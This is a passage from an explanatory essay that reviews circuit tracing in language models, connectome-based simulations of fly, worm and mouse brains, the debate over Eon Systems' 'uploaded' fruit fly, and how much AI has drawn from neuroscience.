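$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda S$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation. $S$ is a penalty for feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. With so few features active at once, many of them turn out to respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

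They then choose one prompt and replace the neurons with the features. The imitation is imperfect, so they add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the result match the original exactly on that prompt. They also hold attention fixed as it was in the original run. The direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. By following these effects back from the predicted word to the prompt, researchers obtain a graph of the steps in between, which is their proposed circuit. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections. They therefore keep roughly the most influential tenth of the nodes, at the price of about a fifth of the behaviour explained, and group related features by hand.

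So far the researchers have only a hypothesis, since the imitation may work differently from the model. They test it by suppressing or activating the features in question in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### What circuit tracing explains and leaves out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

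This goes well beyond anything in the microprocessor study. The researchers identified an intermediate step, predicted the effect of changing it, and were right. They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so even this answer has more than one cause.

But they report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues built imitations of a smaller model with 18 layers. The best, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of test prompts when it ran without corrections. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. In one representative graph, they could trace about 61 per cent of the influence on the output all the way back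 to the prompt through features. The rest came through error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

The method also does not explain attention, which it holds fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had picked 1945 over the other two years.

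In a simpler kind of experiment, researchers remove a group of neurons and see how the model's answer changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) discusses an example from the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons that it had linked to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The chosen neurons clearly matter, but the remaining probability of 0.24 suggests that other parts of the network also support the answer.

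It is less clear that Goodfire's 18 neurons are "*Lion King* neurons". The paper raises the question of whether 17 would have been enough, and reports experiments on other models in which a group of neurons could pass the comparison with random ones yet show no sign of holding information specific to the question. Such a group would resemble the transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong*. A better check than setting the neurons to zero is to give them the activity they have on a different prompt, because a group that does some general job should tolerate the swap. The paper did not test Goodfire's neurons and does not claim to refute the result.

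These networks also bear on Byrnes's claim that people could build a brain-like intelligence without deciphering what any adult brain has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the designers of a neural network specify how it learns but not what it learns. Language models have become very capable while their makers understand little of what is inside them. This makes Byrnes's claim seem more plausible, but it also makes the hope of soon understanding an emulation once it is running seem weaker.

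### Fast experiments and missing theories

Complete access makes causal experiments easy to run in large numbers. Testing every transistor on every game took about 10,500 runs, each from the same starting point, which no laboratory could do with animals. Pruning an emulation by trial and error would use the same kind of test.

Researchers can see every part of a system and still not know what to look for. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part affects a behaviour and showing what the part does. Even the effect is hard to measure cleanly in a language model, because later parts of the network often compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, and the amount of compensation varies with the input.

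An experiment on mice shows how much a good hypothesis helps. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts what it will do. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can sustain the plan and restore it in the other. With an emulation, a researcher could run both tests in an afternoon, but would first have to think of the three possibilities.

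## Computer models of animal brains and what they explain

Researchers already stimulate and silence neurons in computer models of worm, fly and mouse nervous systems, though nobody yet has an emulation to run such experiments on. Most of these models start from a connectome, so they also give some idea of how much a brain's wiring can explain by itself. Others start from recordings of neural activity and leave out the wiring.

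### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the central brain of an adult fruit fly with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Its voltage $v$ rises when excitatory input arrives and drifts back to a resting value $v_0$ when the input stops:

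$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = (v_0 - v) + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Here $g$ is the input still acting on the neuron, and the constants $\tau_m$ and $\tau_s$ (20 and 5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts. If $v$ climbs to −45, the neuron spikes, drops back to −52, and cannot spike again for 2.2 milliseconds. Shortly afterwards, the input of each neuron it connects to changes by

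$$\Delta g = s \, n \, w$$

where $n$ is the number of synapses between the two neurons, $s$ is +1 if the sender excites and −1 if it inhibits, and $w$ is the effect of a single synapse. With $w$ at 0.275 millivolts, one spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses. Most neurons therefore need many spikes to reach them within a short time.

The values of $n$ came from the connectome, and those of $s$ from software that guesses each neuron's transmitter from microscope images. Most of the other numbers came from earlier recordings and models of flies. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only $w$. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), which reused the same settings, reports that they chose $w$ so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would fire MN9, a motor neuron that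 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. That response is therefore not a prediction, but it does depend on the wiring. MN9 fired in all 100 simulations with the real connection strengths, and in only one of 100 when the strengths were shuffled at random.

Tests on living flies are better evidence. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, and was wrong about four. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92, because only 14 types had any effect. It is more impressive that the model identified ten of those 14 with only one false positive. Across all 164 predictions they could test, Shiu and colleagues count 91 per cent as correct, or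 84 per cent without these 106.

A few of the predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from accepting very sweet food. Bitter-sensing neurons were strong enough to stop it. Living flies behaved as the model predicted.

Researchers can also use the model to find possible explanations for how a circuit behaves. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same neuron in the fly's grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, but only the first group activates it strongly. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that act on the same target. When the researchers silenced those three, the second group activated the target too. This is a small piece of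 reverse engineering, and it was possible only because the researchers could silence any neuron in the model. Nobody has tested the explanation in a fly yet.

In the silencing experiments, only 14 of the 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could make MN9 fire when stimulated also noticeably reduced its firing when silenced one at a time. Silencing a neuron generally mattered most when the sugar signal was weak, because other neurons could make up for the loss when it was strong. An engineer pruning a brain emulation would therefore delete too much if they tested deletions only on easy inputs, such as strong sugar signals.

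The model's failures also help show what it leaves out. One type of neuron, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis but does nothing in the model. It probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which releases the motor pathway. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so Phantom has no inhibition to remove. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. The model doesn't include neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals. In real flies, disabling a gene needed to process neuropeptides eliminated Usnea's role in feeding.

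These results favour Hanson more than one might expect. Byrnes worries that copying a brain would require characterising a huge number of different components, but this model has a single type of neuron that either excites or inhibits. That was enough to get most of the tested predictions right, at least about which neurons drive feeding and grooming. But a wiring diagram would not show how Usnea works, which makes it similar to Byrnes's oxytocin example. Feeding and grooming are also reflexes that biologists had studied for years. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly on circuits that depend heavily on neuromodulators or on constant background inhibition, which may include much of the human brain.

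### Using a circuit's purpose to fill in missing numbers

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) treated the properties of the cells as unknown and used deep learning to find them. They modelled the motion-detecting pathways of the fly's eye and optic lobe, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, with a scaling factor for each pair of cell types. This left 734 parameters to find, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

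They then ran the network on video sequences and adjusted the 734 numbers until a small decoder could determine from the network's activity how each part of the picture was moving. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, and motion is a change over time, so the fly network had to detect the motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their networks without recordings from flies, so they could use such recordings to test the networks. They trained 50, kept the ten that detected motion best, and compared those ten with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Biologists had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the median of the ten networks' predictions was right for all 32, compared with about 16 for guessing. The networks also correctly predicted that two families of neuron, T4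 and T5, detect moving edges.

Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the full wiring but random settings predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark well, but not which direction of motion it responds to. Networks that learned the task but had only a rough account of which cell types connect to which predicted the recordings poorly. Even together, the wiring and the task did not fully determine the settings, which differed across the 50 trained networks. How closely the networks agree on a prediction gives some idea of how far to trust it.

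The researchers used their knowledge of what the circuit is for to work out what its cells must be like. This is closer to Byrnes's approach than to Hanson's plan, which would measure each cell type and then see what the circuit did. It worked because detecting motion is a well-defined task that a computer can score. It is hard to think of a comparable training task for a patch of human cortex whose function nobody knows.

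### Half of a worm in fine detail

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, models *C. elegans* in much more physical detail. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026), which reuses BAAIWorm's brain model, lists 136 realistically shaped neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 14 families of membrane channels. The neurons connect through 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells and are absent from Shiu's model.

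The worm has 302 neurons, so the model omits more than half of them. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), the model covers a circuit for sensing and moving, and people should treat it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not as a digital twin of the animal. In a passage reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), the builders say they first assembled the neurons and connections from published data. The model then had an accurate structure but no realistic activity across the network, so they optimised it.

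When the model is connected to a simulated body and environment, the worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. This is weaker evidence than Shiu's predictions, because the builders had already tuned the network towards realistic activity, and many differently tuned networks might also produce the same zigzag.

### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and starts eating, while lights representing neurons flicker beside it. Millions of people saw the posts.

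Eon Systems soon published a technical explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints, and added the vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. For example, dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and if the right neurons in the brain model then fire, the body starts a grooming routine.

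Real flies have over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. Eon Systems used only a handful of these and a few motor neurons. Two types control turning, one controls forward speed, and MN9 triggers eating. Separate controllers, which others had trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine. The company admits that it set the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, and calls the visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. It also accepts that the model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and that the result does not prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

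These admissions did not satisfy the critics, who objected mostly to the word "upload". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model produces most of the movement. Its built-in controllers can turn a noisy or badly timed command into a neat step, so a viewer cannot tell a good brain model from a bad one. The environment was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at any moment, which a short script might have chosen. Carboncopies Foundation adds that the activity on display came from the vision model, while Shiu's model gave the commands, and that the vision model does not represent any particular fly. It wants evidence from inside the model, for example that the virtual fly's internal compass works like a real fly's.

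Srinivas Turaga, who co-wrote the vision study, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published the specifics, so nobody could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. The Transmitter also reports that Eon joined the pieces using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Eon's own account differs somewhat, describing links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, the details of how to walk came from outside the connectome.

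Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Under the definition he helped Zanichelli and colleagues write, Eon's fly may partly count as an emulation when it decides to eat or groom, because Shiu's team had already tested those circuits without a body, but not when it walks, because it lacks the nerve cord that turns commands into coordinated leg movements.

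### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a preprint that illustrated Turaga's worry. They connected a simulation of all 302 neurons in the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and called the result a "digital sphinx". They routed signals from the fly's legs and body to the worm's sensory neurons at random. The worm's motor neurons fed an artificial network, the decoder. The team left the worm network untrained and used deep reinforcement learning to train the decoder to move the fly's legs as a real fly does.

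The model fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordinated legs, even though almost everything about its brain was wrong for a fly. Worms have no legs, and the connectome that Minnick and colleagues used has 391 motor neurons for a fly's legs alone, which is more neurons than the worm has in total.

This was possible because the flexible decoder learned to turn the worm network's activity into the next movement, whatever the neurons originally did. As the legs move, their signals set off varied activity in the network, which carries some information about what the legs have recently been doing. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons give enough randomness to map onto fly legs. The walking therefore tests the brain, the decoder and the body together, and the decoder can hide almost any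 fault in the brain.

*A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* similarly uses BAAIWorm's 136 neurons to help a robot handle objects. A trained network turns camera images into currents for the model's 15 sensory neurons, and another turns the voltages of its 80 motor neurons into movements. The second network also receives information from the camera that bypasses the model's neurons. The system may be useful, but it explains little about worms, because they never needed to perform this task.

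When a trained component, such as a decoder, sits between a brain model and the behaviour it produces, behaviour that matches the animal's is weak evidence that the mechanism matches too. This is a serious problem for someone who hopes to learn how flies walk by taking the model apart, because the answer would mostly be in the decoder, but not for someone who only wants a walking virtual fly. The objection applies much less to the vision model, because its decoder could not detect motion on its own and the researchers checked the individual neurons against recordings.

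Cowley suggested replacing the connectome with a randomly connected one as a control, to see whether the behaviour survives. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran roughly this test in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They used the fly's connectome as the layout of a controller for a virtual fly, then trained it to walk and turn by imitation and reinforcement learning. On the sharpest turns, its average angle error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 degrees for a network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, and 13.9 degrees for an ordinary artificial network.

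The fly's wiring helps, but a controller with scrambled wiring can still learn to walk. The better score with the real wiring also does not show that the controller works like a fly's brain. Jin and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory. In Shiu's model it is inhibitory, as researchers have found it to be in at least one part of the fly's brain. One of the two models must have the wrong sign for many neurons, yet both perform well on their own tests.

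### Running the wiring without training

The remaining option is to train nothing, which Minnick and colleagues tried in a preprint of October 2026. They used a connectome that covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a single fly, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and kept every one of Shiu's settings. (Some 6,400 of the "neurons" carry other labels in the data, mostly as glia, the brain's supporting cells. They were left in and hardly ever fire.)

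The researchers first wrote down what would count as success, then stimulated 15 pathways with known roles, of which seven passed. A pathway tended to work if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input synapses. Some of the failures had clear causes. For example, when something looms towards a fly, visual neurons excite a large cell called the giant fibre, which makes the fly take off. In the model the giant fibre fired but its motor neuron did not, because in real flies gap junctions help to link the two and the connectome records only chemical synapses. The signal got through once the researchers manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

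Two of the seven passes are less convincing than they look. Stimulating either of two types of steering neuron met the written criterion by increasing the drive to the legs on the stimulated side. But in the simulated body, this turns the fly away from that side, whereas real flies turn towards it. One of the two types, DNa02, steers real flies by shortening the strides on its own side. This requires ongoing activity that DNa02 can reduce, and as with Phantom, a silent network has none.

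Some results also failed to carry over to the new connectome. Stimulating the sugar neurons 100 times a second reliably fired MN9 in Shiu's model, but this model needed a stronger stimulus. Stimulating the water-sensing neurons also fired MN9 in Shiu's model but did not fire it at all in this one. The two connectomes come from different flies and used different methods of detecting synapses. In one important class of neuron, the new connectome has about a fifth as many outgoing synapses per cell as an earlier map. It is therefore hard to tell whether the results differ because of the flies or because of how they were mapped.

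Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a virtual fly body using two fixed rules rather than trained links. One rule turned smells and sights into neural activity, and the other turned that activity into movement. The fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources across nine walled arenas. When the researchers gave each neuron random partners but kept its number of connections the same, the fly reached 18 per cent. When they ignored the brain's responses and replayed the original leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, it reached 2 per cent. The behaviour depends on the real wiring and on continuous feedback from the senses.

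How much the wiring contributes to navigation is less clear. A hand-written rule compares the smell on the left and right and works out which way to turn. The brain model supplies one number, which sets how strongly the fly turns towards the smell or away from it. That number is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance in the mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about smells. With the mushroom body's 4,608 neurons disconnected, the fly walked normally but reached none of the three smell sources in a test arena. When the researchers then fixed the balance at a constant positive value, the fly reached all three in every run, so a single fixed number could replace the whole mushroom body in this task.

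Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the rescue shows where the fault lay, but not that the connectome computes the turn. Their result still answers Turaga's worry better than Eon's video did, because they ran the scrambled network under the same rules and it failed. But the explanation it provides is fairly narrow: the fly's wiring carries information about a smell through several layers of neurons and produces a signal in favour of approaching it.

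They also deleted neurons in increasing numbers. After they removed a random fifth, the fly still reached an average of 2.5 of the three sources. When they removed only the 1 per cent with the most synapses, it reached none, because its legs had almost stopped. The effect of deletions is therefore hard to predict from their number without knowing which neurons were removed, and this also makes it difficult to prune a walking circuit down to its essentials.

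### Models fitted to activity

No one has mapped the whole mouse brain because it is far too large. The largest piece with dense wiring data is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Some researchers have therefore trained artificial networks to predict recorded activity without copying any wiring.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, published in 2025, describes a neural network that models several areas of the mouse visual cortex. It learned from the neural activity of mice watching natural videos, then accurately predicted how their neurons would respond to still images and patterns of noise, which were absent from its training. The network has a core shared across all the mice, so researchers need only a limited amount of data to model a new mouse.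 The resulting model performs better than one trained on the new mouse alone.

This is mildly encouraging for lo-fi uploading, whose supporters also hope to learn most of a model from many animals and the rest from a single animal. But the model predicts only the activity of visual neurons in mice watching images, not what a mouse remembers or decides to do.

The model is a simulation by the definitions used here. Its internal units do not correspond to neurons in the mouse, so deleting one would be an experiment only on the model. The model can still help to explain how the cortex is organised. Researchers used it to describe what each recorded neuron in the mapped cubic millimetre responds to, then compared these descriptions with the wiring. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports that neurons in one part of this tissue tend to be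 more tolerant of changes in the image than the neurons that send them signals.

Researchers can also use these methods to test a model quickly on living animals. They record thousands of neurons while a mouse views natural images, and train a network to predict the responses. They then use the network to design new images that should excite a particular neuron, and show these to the same mouse. If the neuron responds as predicted, the model has passed a test on images that nobody had chosen beforehand. Brunton's sphinx would have had no comparable way to make predictions about a living fly's neurons.

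### Missing recordings and frozen synapses

All of these models are limited by a lack of data. No one has recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so modellers cannot check a simulated brain against a complete recording of a real one. Recordings from larval zebrafish come closest, covering about 80 per cent of the brain, but they typically capture only one to 30 images a second and last minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues add that data on both activity and wiring from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Modellers usually have to combine one animal's connectome with recordings from others.

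Neuromodulators are harder still. Animals use hundreds of these chemical signals, and sensors exist for only a few. A virtual fly in Shiu's model cannot become hungry. Making its sugar neurons more sensitive might imitate hunger well enough for a single reflex, but it would not reproduce the many other ways hunger changes a fly's behaviour.

Most of the models also have no plasticity, so even a perfect version would be a frozen emulation. Researchers did change the synapses in the vision model by training it, but they did this from outside to find the missing numbers, which is not how a fly learns. A frozen emulation of a human translator might still translate, because the skill is already in the synapses, and could perhaps hold a sentence in mind through continuing activity, but it could not form a lasting memory of a client's preferred terms. Some synapses also change within seconds in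 normal use, so a frozen emulation might fail sooner than expected.

A finer scan of the same kind would not solve this, because at best it would show the strength of a synapse at one moment, not the rule by which experience changes it. That rule may differ between classes of synapse and may depend on chemicals that the images do not show.

Minnick and colleagues' attempt to add learning to their virtual fly shows some of the difficulty. Real flies can learn to avoid a smell when dopamine, which signals punishment in this case, weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body. The researchers wrote a rule that weakens these synapses whenever a smell and a punishment signal occur together. After training, all 20 virtual flies turned away from the source of the smell, and none reached it.

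At first, though, the flies had not learned anything about the smell. Punishment without the smell had almost the same effect. In real flies, a smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main input cells, the Kenyon cells. In the model, about two thirds of them fired all the time, even without a smell, so any punishment weakened their synapses. Part of the problem was that the software had labelled as excitatory a type of neuron that normally quietens these cells. Correcting this was not enough, and the researchers also had to cut the output of another class of neurons to 15 per cent of its original strength. After that, all 20 flies punished without the smell still approached it, and none of those punished with it did.

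The error had therefore ruined learning but hardly affected navigation. The unmodified fly found 95 per cent of its odour sources even though most of its Kenyon cells were firing constantly, and the error was not visible in the way it walked.

The researchers also had to choose which synapses could change, what delivered the punishment signal and how fast learning went. The speed mattered a great deal: all 20 simulated flies still reached the smell after training at one learning rate, but none did at three times that rate. The form of the rule mattered less. The first version weakened a synapse only if the receiving neuron had fired, which is not necessary in real flies. Removing this condition did not change the simulated flies' behaviour in the main tests. Again, the researchers could not tell from behaviour which mechanism was right, and they knew only because others had already done the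 experiment on living flies.

A human emulation would need such rules for every kind of synapse that changes with learning, and few people would agree to the experiments that revealed the fly's. A slightly wrong rule might be worse than none. An emulated translator whose synapses never changed would at least keep its skill, while one whose synapses changed slightly wrongly with each sentence could pass every test at first and then gradually lose its French. The virtual flies' training episodes lasted six seconds, which is probably too short to reveal such gradual errors.

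## What artificial intelligence has taken from brain science so far

Minnick and colleagues had to write their virtual fly's learning rule themselves, because a connectome does not contain one. AI developers need learning rules too, and some of their best ideas are often said to have come from the brain. If so, a working emulation should be a rich source of further ideas. If AI has advanced mostly without drawing on the brain, anyone who wants general intelligence has less reason to emulate a brain.

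Researchers disagree about how much AI has taken from neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, call neuroscience a rich source of new algorithms and network designs. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Nobody can test how AI would have developed without neuroscience, but the dates and details of each idea give some indication of who is right.

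### Artificial neurons and convolutional networks

The artificial neuron clearly came from biology. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of idealised neurons could carry out logical operations, and in 1958 Rosenblatt used such neurons to recognise patterns. A modern artificial neuron computes

$$y = \phi\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are its inputs, the $w_i$ are the strengths of its connections, $b$ is a constant and $\phi$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. It has no spikes, dendrites or chemistry. Even the identical neurons in Shiu's fly model are more realistic, since their voltage builds up and fades over time. Ullman (2019), writing in *Science*, calls this a "highly reductionist approach" to modelling the cortex. He finds it unsurprising that early AI researchers looked to the brain, because nervous systems were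 then the only known systems that carried out complex computations.

Backpropagation, the usual method of training these networks, draws little from biology. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Neuroscientists still debate whether brains do anything similar.

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years, also began with a discovery about the brain. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to light in one small part of the visual field. Fukushima drew on their work in 1980 to design a network whose units each take input from a small patch of an image. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train such a network to read handwritten digits.

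In a convolutional layer, many units look for the same pattern in different places:

$$y_p = \phi\left(\sum_k w_k x_{p+k}\right)$$

The weights $w_k$ are the same at every position $p$. A unit that covers a three-by-three patch of pixels therefore needs nine weights, however large the image. If each of 10,000 positions had its own weights, the layer would need 90,000.

As Gershman points out, Hubel and Wiesel's data contradicted this assumption. The cells they recorded responded to patches that differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Some cells responded to only one eye and others to both. A faithful copy of the visual cortex would have kept this variety and lost the saving in weights. The idea came from brain science, but it became practical in AI partly because engineers ignored some of the biology. Neuroscientists later used the networks as models of the visual cortex.

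### Dopamine and replay

Temporal-difference learning is a way of learning to predict rewards. Let $V(s)$ be the reward a system expects from situation $s$ onwards. After each step, the system compares its old expectation with what it now knows:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \delta$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. If a tone always comes before a drink of juice, the juice at first produces a large error $\delta$. After enough repetitions the system expects juice as soon as the tone sounds, so the tone produces the error instead.

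Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like $\delta$. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, switch to firing at the tone once the animal has learned that it signals juice, and fall quiet if the juice then doesn't come. Sutton published the algorithm in 1988, before the well-known 1997 paper on dopamine, although this is sometimes described as a case of AI learning from the brain.

Sutton and his colleague Barto took a serious interest in how animals learn. Gershman compares their 1981 paper on conditioning with a 1990 chapter that explained largely the same experiments. Only the chapter uses temporal-difference learning. In between, they had worked out what mathematical problem a learner has to solve, and Gershman infers that the animal data did little to inspire them. This seems slightly too strong, because the experiments may have shown them which problem to work on. Still, the experiments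 were on behaviour, and Sutton and Barto needed to know almost nothing about neurons to use them.

Experience replay has a similar history. A system that learns a game stores each step it takes, then trains on random samples of these as well as on the latest step. This lets it use each experience many times and makes it less likely to forget earlier lessons. The AI researcher Lin introduced the method in 1992. Two years later, neuroscientists reported that during sleep, cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, repeat patterns from the animal's earlier activity. DeepMind's researchers used replay in a program that played Atari games and have credited theories of memory in the brain for this, so the biology may have encouraged them to adopt it. They needed very little of the biological detail. Rats often replay a route at high speed, forwards or backwards, whereas the standard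 algorithm picks old steps at random.

### Transformers and large-scale training

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has a much weaker connection with the brain. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translating text. Its attention mechanism is named after a concept from psychology, but it works by matching positions in a text against one another. This calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which suits graphics chips. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, rather than one after another as a person hears them.

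Developers then found that a language model's errors fall fairly predictably as they add data, computing power and connections. Much of the progress since has come from larger models and practical improvements such as better selection of training data, none of which required a new discovery about neurons.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post arguing that emulations would be of little use around the time advanced AI arrives, sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. It finds a strong influence on two, the neural network itself and convolutional networks, and a weak influence on five, including temporal-difference learning and experience replay. It finds no influence on the other 13, which include backpropagation and the transformer. Someone else might classify a few of the advances differently, but it would be hard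 to attribute the recent ones to neuroscience.

Gershman thinks a deeper cause of the limited borrowing is that researchers cannot recognise a brain's computational principles without first having some idea of what they are looking for. Neuroscientists took information theory from communications engineering and models of memory from statistical physics. More recently, many have turned to deep networks for theories of perception, thought and action (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020). Jonas and Kording met the same difficulty with the microprocessor, and an emulation would likewise give researchers far better data but not the theory.

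Researchers still borrow from the brain for narrow tasks. The Brighter Side of News' *Fruit fly-inspired AI learns smells quickly with far less memory* describes Spi-Fly, a network from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology modelled on the fly's smell circuit. Its inputs connect at random to 1,000 hidden units, and competition keeps only a few of these active for each smell, much as inhibition does among a fly's Kenyon cells. Because different smells activate mostly different units, the network can learn a new smell without disturbing what it has already learned. On one set of sensor recordings covering ten chemicals, it performed best after only three examples of each. On another dataset, conventional training eventually did better. The researchers copied only the circuit's general arrangement, not the connections of any particular fly.

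### Engines, aircraft and the only working example

In *Book Review: Age of Em*, Alexander (2016) argues that engineers have always built new technology before they understood the relevant biology. They built car engines from the physics of combustion, without imitating the proteins that make muscles contract. Birds inspired the Wright brothers, but their first aeroplane did not flap its wings. Power stations burn coal or split uranium rather than reproduce the chemistry cells use to release energy from food. Alexander therefore expected purpose-built AI to arrive before brain emulations, whereas Hanson, the book's author, expected it to take centuries longer.

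This is doubtful as a general law, since Alexander chose the examples and the artificial neuron is a partial exception. But it describes the history of AI rather well, because engineers took some early inspiration from nature and then developed their own methods. Alexander complained that AI researchers had beaten chess grandmasters while emulation researchers were still struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle. A simulated worm can now wriggle, but AI has advanced much further in the same period.

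Developers built today's general-purpose AI systems without emulating a brain. As of late 2026, these systems can hold a conversation, write and test software, and solve research-level problems in mathematics, though they still often need human help with long projects. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the appendices to the post on emulation and the AI transition, which include estimates of the equipment and staff needed to scan a human brain.

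Hassabis and colleagues give an obvious reason to keep studying the brain, which they call "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". This argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2017, because engineers can now study and improve other systems with broad abilities. Still, no other system has the full range of human abilities and learns them from so little experience.

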